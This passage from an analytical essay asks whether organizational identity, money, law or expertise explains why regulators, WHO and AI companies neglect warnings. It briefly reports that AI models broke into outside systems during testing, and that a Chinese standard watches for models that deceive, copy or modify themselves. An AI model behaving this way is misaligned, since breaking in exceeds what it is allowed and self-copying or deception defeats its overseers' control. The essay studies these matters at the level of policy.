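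The AI Office was too new to have a reputation to guard, so Carpenter's theory explains little about its list. The list closely resembles the companies' frameworks, probably because people from the same small field advised on both. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed manifestos by people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want faster progress, and scholars who emphasize present injustice. They argue that each group's story could narrow the range of policies that governments consider. Their evidence shows how the stories differ, and researchers could look for the stories' effects in documents like the EU code.

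The Federal Trade Commission protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from keeping users engaged. It can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. OpenAI's investigators had not been asking similar questions in early 2025. A consumer agency would naturally ask them because it starts with the customer rather than the model. But Reuters had published Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children a month earlier, and parents were suing over their children's deaths, so any agency with the necessary power would have been under pressure to act.

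China's internet regulator began by regulating content. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions and make sure they refuse at least 95% of those they shouldn't answer. It also recommends watching for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but sets no test for these behaviors. In September 2025, a new version of the national AI safety framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. This put China at the point on the five-step scale where a regulator has named the danger but does not yet require anyone to measure it.

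China's censors have since moved beyond their usual work. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots, which would require companies to watch for emotional dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours. This has little in common with controlling what people read, except that the same officials already supervise the companies.

### Law, ministers and room to choose

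Most of this happens because agencies do what laws and politicians tell them to. The FDA watched its deadlines because Congress was watching them. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the British institute to test models wherever they came from. The Federal Trade Commission has no legal authority to regulate biological weapons, no matter how its staff see their job.

When a regulator's priorities change but the law does not, politics is often a better explanation than the regulator's idea of its job. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred a company called Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews, because people could use it to produce fake ones. The commission cancelled the order in December 2025. It still had the same statute and many of the same staff, but its leadership was new and the US president wanted fewer limits on AI.

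The American AI centre is even more exposed to such changes, because it has had no statute of its own. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passes a law like this, researchers could compare the centre's choices before and after to help show how much a legal mandate matters.

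An agency can also influence its ministers. On 29 November 2026 the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

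In an earlier book, Carpenter argued that American agencies with strong reputations won independence by persuading politicians to want what the agencies already wanted. The institute may have influenced Burnham in the same way. He called it a "global asset", and its researchers had been publishing on oversight for six months before he took up the subject. But he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyberattack had just hit his government's pensions ministry, so he might have reached the same view without the letter.

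Each EU country has its own authority to enforce a shared data protection law, so comparing their decisions comes close to a clean test of whether agencies with the same law choose differently. In February 2023, Italy's authority barred Replika, an app for creating AI friends, from using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month it imposed the same ban on ChatGPT, which went offline in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so the other authorities had the same power to act, but none of them blocked ChatGPT.

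The Italian authority had acted similarly in January 2021, when it ordered TikTok to block users whose age it couldn't confirm after the death of a ten-year-old girl. An agency that sees itself as a protector of children, and has been praised for it, could well decide that it should act against a chatbot itself, while neighbouring regulators would refer the matter to a working group. Those regulators did set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023. But the Italian authority's board has four members, and one or two unusually determined ones could have produced the same record whatever the rest of the staff believed.

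## Whether identity explains the pattern better than money, law or expertise

Most apparent examples of identity's influence, including the Italian authority's record on chatbots, also have a rival explanation. This is a problem for premise 4, which holds that identity has an effect beyond those of money, law and expertise.

### What the rivals predict

| Explanation | Warnings an organization would neglect | What would change its response |
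|---|---|---|
| Identity | Those that contradict members' view of the organization, even if acting on them is cheap | New members, or a new view of the organization |
| Material interest | Those that are expensive to act on | Fines, lawsuits, subsidies |
| Legal duty | Those that no law covers | A new law |
| Lack of expertise or measures | Those outside the staff's training | Hiring, or a new test |
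| Division of labour | Those that fall between teams | Giving one person the job |
| Fear of speaking up | Those that would annoy a superior | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation |
| Honest disagreement | Those that members think improbable | Better evidence |

Anyone trying to improve an organization needs to know which explanation applies, because a fine will do little if no staff can recognize the danger, and hiring specialists won't help much if they are afraid to speak.

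The rows overlap, though. If Lynn Eden is right, American nuclear planners couldn't calculate fire damage because their bombing doctrine had led them to hire experts on blast. A researcher who set aside everything expertise explains would also set aside some of identity's influence. An organization could therefore fail the test of premise 4 even if its identity had indirectly caused most of the neglect.

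Companies' own writing mixes identity with self-interest. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 public safety documents from three chatbot companies. The documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable. De and colleagues argue that such language strengthens the companies' authority and limits outside oversight. On this reading, a safety-minded identity is partly a way to serve the company's interests. But staff may still believe what these documents say, and public documents can't show whether they do.

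Honest disagreement could also explain why some organizations neglect certain risks. In the University College London survey that Karanam helped to analyse, few AI researchers named extinction as their main worry. A company that hired from this group could neglect loss of control without being defensive. Opinion may also have changed with events. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend. If opinion did shift, that would suggest many researchers were responding to evidence.

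### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher considers identity and interest equally likely to explain why a company neglects certain dangers. She then learns that the company ignored a warning that was both expensive to act on and embarrassing to accept. If the company would ignore such a warning 60% of the time under either explanation, she should still consider the two equally likely.

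Now suppose managers had little to lose by acting on the ignored warning, but it contradicted the company's idea of itself. Neglect might then be 60% likely if identity is the cause and only 20% likely if interest is. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the odds become three to one in favour of identity, or a 75% chance that it is the better of the two.

Heeded warnings are evidence too. If the company had acted, which was 40% likely if identity explains its behaviour and 80% likely if interest does, the odds would have moved to two to one in favour of interest. One ignored warning and one heeded warning would together leave the odds at three to two for identity. A researcher who collects only ignored warnings will become far too confident in the identity explanation.

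The calculation compares only two explanations. If fear of speaking up also makes the neglect 60% likely, the neglect is not evidence for identity over fear. Nobody knows the real percentages, but rough guesses are enough to show which cases are worth looking for.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The most useful cases are those in which identity and interest pull in opposite directions.

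| | Cheap to act on | Expensive to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Warning fits the identity | Both predict action | Identity predicts action, interest predicts neglect |
| Warning contradicts the identity | Identity predicts neglect, interest predicts action | Both predict neglect |

Handwashing is an old example of advice that was cheap to follow but that people found insulting. In Vienna in 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis showed that it greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever in a maternity clinic. According to Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, his colleagues resented the implication that they were hurting their patients. His hospital dismissed him, and the profession accepted handwashing only after his death. Because handwashing costs almost nothing, financial interest is a poor explanation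 for the resistance. But Semmelweis was also brash, and the medical theory of the time gave doctors no reason to expect handwashing to work, so honest disagreement could explain much of the rejection.

TEPCO's failure to waterproof its battery rooms is a more recent case that may belong in the same cell of the table, though waterproofing them would have cost some money.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms belongs in the opposite cell, since the company acted on an expensive warning that suited its self-image. Some of its staff have also acted against their own interests. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, left after four months, while employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His choice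 is good evidence that he meant what he said, but a person who believed the danger was real would have made the same choice, whatever his professional identity.

Another approach is to compare organizations with similar interests but different identities. In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sold similar products, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Models from both companies had broken into outside systems during testing. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced it was slowing the release of its Astra model. It later decided that only trusted testers would have access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first.

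Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. If identity were the main influence, Anthropic, which calls itself safety-first, should have slowed down first, but it didn't pause general releases of new advanced models until November. If staying at the frontier is also part of Anthropic's identity, then identity does predict what happened in August, but it would fit the opposite result equally well, so this result isn't evidence for it. The comparison is also imperfect because the two companies' models may have performed differently in tests.

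The companies' safety frameworks count against identity in a similar way, since firms with very different missions cover much the same dangers.

An even better comparison would be one organization whose identity changed while its interests stayed the same. Such cases are rare, because a merger, a disaster or a new chief executive usually changes the budget or the legal position too. The renaming of the British AI institute comes close, but its staff may have kept their old idea of the job. Researchers would need to ask staff how they see their job before and after such a change, and check whether spending on each risk changed with the answers.

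### The World Health Organization and airborne COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) had no sales to protect when it denied that COVID-19 spreads through the air, so its slowness to accept this shows how one organization treated a warning when profit wasn't involved.

On 28 February 2020 WHO released a 90-second video about the new virus. Its script, reproduced in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021), told viewers that the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to travel more than about a metre, and that washing their hands was the best protection. A month later WHO announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT AIRBORNE" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It excepted a few hospital procedures that were thought to release a fine spray.

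Many scientists already thought that people were catching the virus by inhaling aerosols, particles small enough to float. The disagreement had practical consequences. Distance, clean surfaces and plastic screens protect people from droplets, but aerosols call for ventilation, air filters, close-fitting masks and less time indoors. Jimenez and colleagues describe how WHO gave way in stages:

| Date | WHO's position |
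|---|---|
| March 2020 | The virus is not airborne |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible but unlikely |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps, with no explanation of why |
| April 2021 | Aerosols are important, without the word "airborne" |
| December 2021 | The virus spreads through the air at short and long range |

WHO made the last change on 23 December 2021 by quietly editing a web page, according to Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022).

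Jimenez and colleagues trace the resistance to Charles Chapin, an American health official who in 1910 was trying to overcome the ancient belief that foul air causes disease. Chapin argued that most infections pass by touch or in droplets at close range. Infection at close range also fits airborne spread, because people standing close together inhale more of each other's aerosols, but it seemed to confirm Chapin's view. That view became standard in infection control, and errors in it persisted. In July 2020 WHO still put the boundary between falling droplets and floating particles at 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The correct figure is about 100 microns, and a particle that wide has 8,000 times the mass of a 5-micron one.

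Professional identity could explain why nobody corrected the mistake. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that hospital clinicians led infection control and decided what counted as good evidence, while the chemists and engineers who study aerosols had no place on the important committees. WHO commissioned a review of airborne spread without input from aerosol scientists. The reviewers considered only whether anyone had found live virus in the air. Tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox would have failed the same kind of test, although doctors accept all three as airborne.

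There are several other readings of the delay, and each accounts for part of it.

Money mattered even to organizations that sold nothing. If WHO had called the virus airborne, hospital workers could have demanded better masks, which were scarce, and governments would have had to improve ventilation in public buildings. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that health organizations feared the budgetary, legal and labour consequences. That fear explains the reluctance to recommend better masks more fully than it explains eight months without a campaign for opening windows, which costs almost nothing. Still, officials may have realized that any reason for opening windows was also a reason for buying better masks.

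Caution is a more sympathetic explanation, but it doesn't fit what WHO said in March 2020. May Chu, a professor of epidemiology, says in Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022) that WHO tends to be conservative to avoid publishing information that later proves wrong. Some scientists supported its slow approach. But WHO stated as a fact that the virus was not airborne, when a cautious organization would have said it didn't know.

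WHO also lacked expertise, which probably explains the first few weeks. After that, aerosol scientists were offering their knowledge, and health officials rebuffed them.

Embarrassment may explain the later delays. In the same article, Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, distinguishes being slow to change one's mind from being slow to tell people about it. He thinks organizations like WHO fear losing credibility if they admit a mistake. Jimenez and colleagues quote an unnamed government adviser who privately wanted an approach that would save face.

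Comparing WHO with other health authorities helps a little. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention followed almost the same path. In September 2020 it posted a statement accepting airborne spread and took it down three days later, and in May 2021, a week after WHO, it acknowledged that inhaled aerosols were important. The two bodies have different budgets and legal duties, but their advisers belong to the same profession, which suggests that the profession's shared beliefs explain the pattern better than anything peculiar to WHO. However, Japan accepted airborne spread and acted on it early, so those beliefs did not determine every health authority's response.

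An airborne virus does not contradict WHO's purpose of protecting people's health, so the case at first resembles the nuclear planners' neglect of fire, in which specialists overlooked what they hadn't learned to study. But after WHO firmly denied the danger in its March 2020 announcement, accepting the warning meant admitting that it had misinformed the public during a pandemic. That would be painful for any health agency, and it turned an ordinary scientific correction into a threat to WHO's view of itself. This fits premise 3, although losing credibility also means losing influence, so interest could also explain WHO's resistance.

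The main accounts of the episode come from one side of the argument. Several of the people who wrote them, including Trisha Greenhalgh, had publicly argued for airborne spread. In *How Covid-19 spreads*, she and colleagues blame inaccurate early narratives for a flawed response with tragic consequences. They seem to have been right about the virus, but they may not be the best judges of their opponents' motives.

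### Silence at AI companies

Managers can neglect a danger simply because the employees who noticed it kept quiet. In a survey published in October 2026, 82% of AI workers said they had held back a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked for their reasons, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares in their company.

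The survey is weak evidence. Movchan Agency, which conducted it, is a British public relations firm, and such firms benefit when journalists repeat a striking number. In July, *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had reported that the agency was pitching stories to journalists through publicists who didn't exist. Clients said they hadn't known. The percentages also mean little without knowing how many people answered and how the agency found them, and the key points in Mousicos's article include neither. Finally, the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count towards the 82%.

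Even if the figure is right, it may be normal. *Prestige Tax*, an appeal for junior AI safety staff to take part in another survey, cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin in which 85% of employees had withheld something important from a supervisor. That study involved only 40 people, but it predates today's AI companies, so their culture can't explain the 85%.

If silence is this common everywhere, it can't explain why a company acts on one danger and neglects another unless people are quieter about some dangers than others. If identity causes the silence, people should be quietest about dangers that contradict the mission, whereas if fear of superiors causes it, they should be quietest about whatever those superiors have approved. A survey could distinguish the two explanations by asking about each danger separately.

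However, employees may not reveal their worries in a survey. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) describes a consulting firm whose employees filled in a questionnaire and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a good rating, an employee gave a good rating and later described a substantial concern. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI-industry employees who speak up, appears to have designed its survey more carefully than Movchan did. A university ethics board approved it, and respondents don't have to name their employer. But people with a complaint are probably more likely to respond.

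*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) gives a different impression of the leading companies. More than two dozen sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to release their strongest models, or even to train new ones. Some insiders thought researchers could learn to control these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

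These people evidently spoke up, but Mills could only include those willing to talk. Her report and the survey could both be accurate if employees speak freely among colleagues but hold back in front of managers. The split she describes between employees and executives is some evidence against premise 1, since it suggests that members of the same company disagree about its top priority.

Her sources' own explanation is money, and other evidence makes competition a more plausible explanation than a failure to see the danger. Executives have described the danger in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". The article also describes leaders who think that no company can safely slow the race by itself. These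 leaders may carry on because they expect a rival to overtake them if they stop. Since they discuss the danger openly, they are probably not avoiding the thought of it.

The companies deny that they put profit first. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both claims fit what the companies have done since August, but neither shows what they would do if a delay threatened their survival.

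Contracts silence employees in a different way. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. AIWI cites an estimate that OpenAI had barred more than 500 former employees from ever criticizing it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) described growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legal limits on what they could say. Such agreements keep information from the public, but they don't stop an engineer from warning a manager. They therefore better explain why outsiders know so little than why a company ignores a danger.

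### Weaknesses in the evidence

Researchers mostly study organizations that failed. In the worked example, someone who selects only cases of ignored warnings is certain to find an ignored warning under either explanation, so finding one shouldn't change the odds. Details of the case can still help, such as a memo that gives a reason. Greenhalgh and colleagues say they began with disputes that were prominent in the media and familiar to them. They later added Japan as a contrast, which makes their study better than most.

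Hindsight makes the warnings look stronger than they were. In March 2020 WHO also had to consider contaminated surfaces, which turned out to matter much less than the air, but anyone rereading the early evidence today already knows that. Researchers could reduce this bias by giving assessors only the evidence available on a certain date, for both false alarms and warnings that proved correct, and asking them how strong each warning was.

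Identity is also easy to infer from the conduct it is supposed to explain. An observer who saw Anthropic decline to pause in August might conclude that its identity is about staying at the frontier, then cite that identity as the reason it didn't pause.

Much of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from people who left. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) described a run of public warnings and resignations, including that of an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. People who leave may not be representative, and they lose access to internal documents when they go. Even a careful account can sound different depending on which part people repeat. In PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon charges that OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating their competitors than about safety.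 He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what pressure to race would lead to later.

The outside evaluators who have begun working inside AI companies could collect better evidence. They could take every warning that staff recorded in a year, including those that came to nothing, and ask people outside the company to rate how strong each one was and how much it would cost to act on. Other raters could judge whether each warning contradicted how staff had described the company before the year began. If identity matters beyond money, then among equally strong warnings that would cost equally little to act on, companies should respond less to those that contradict the description. This method would still miss warnings that staff were afraid to write down.
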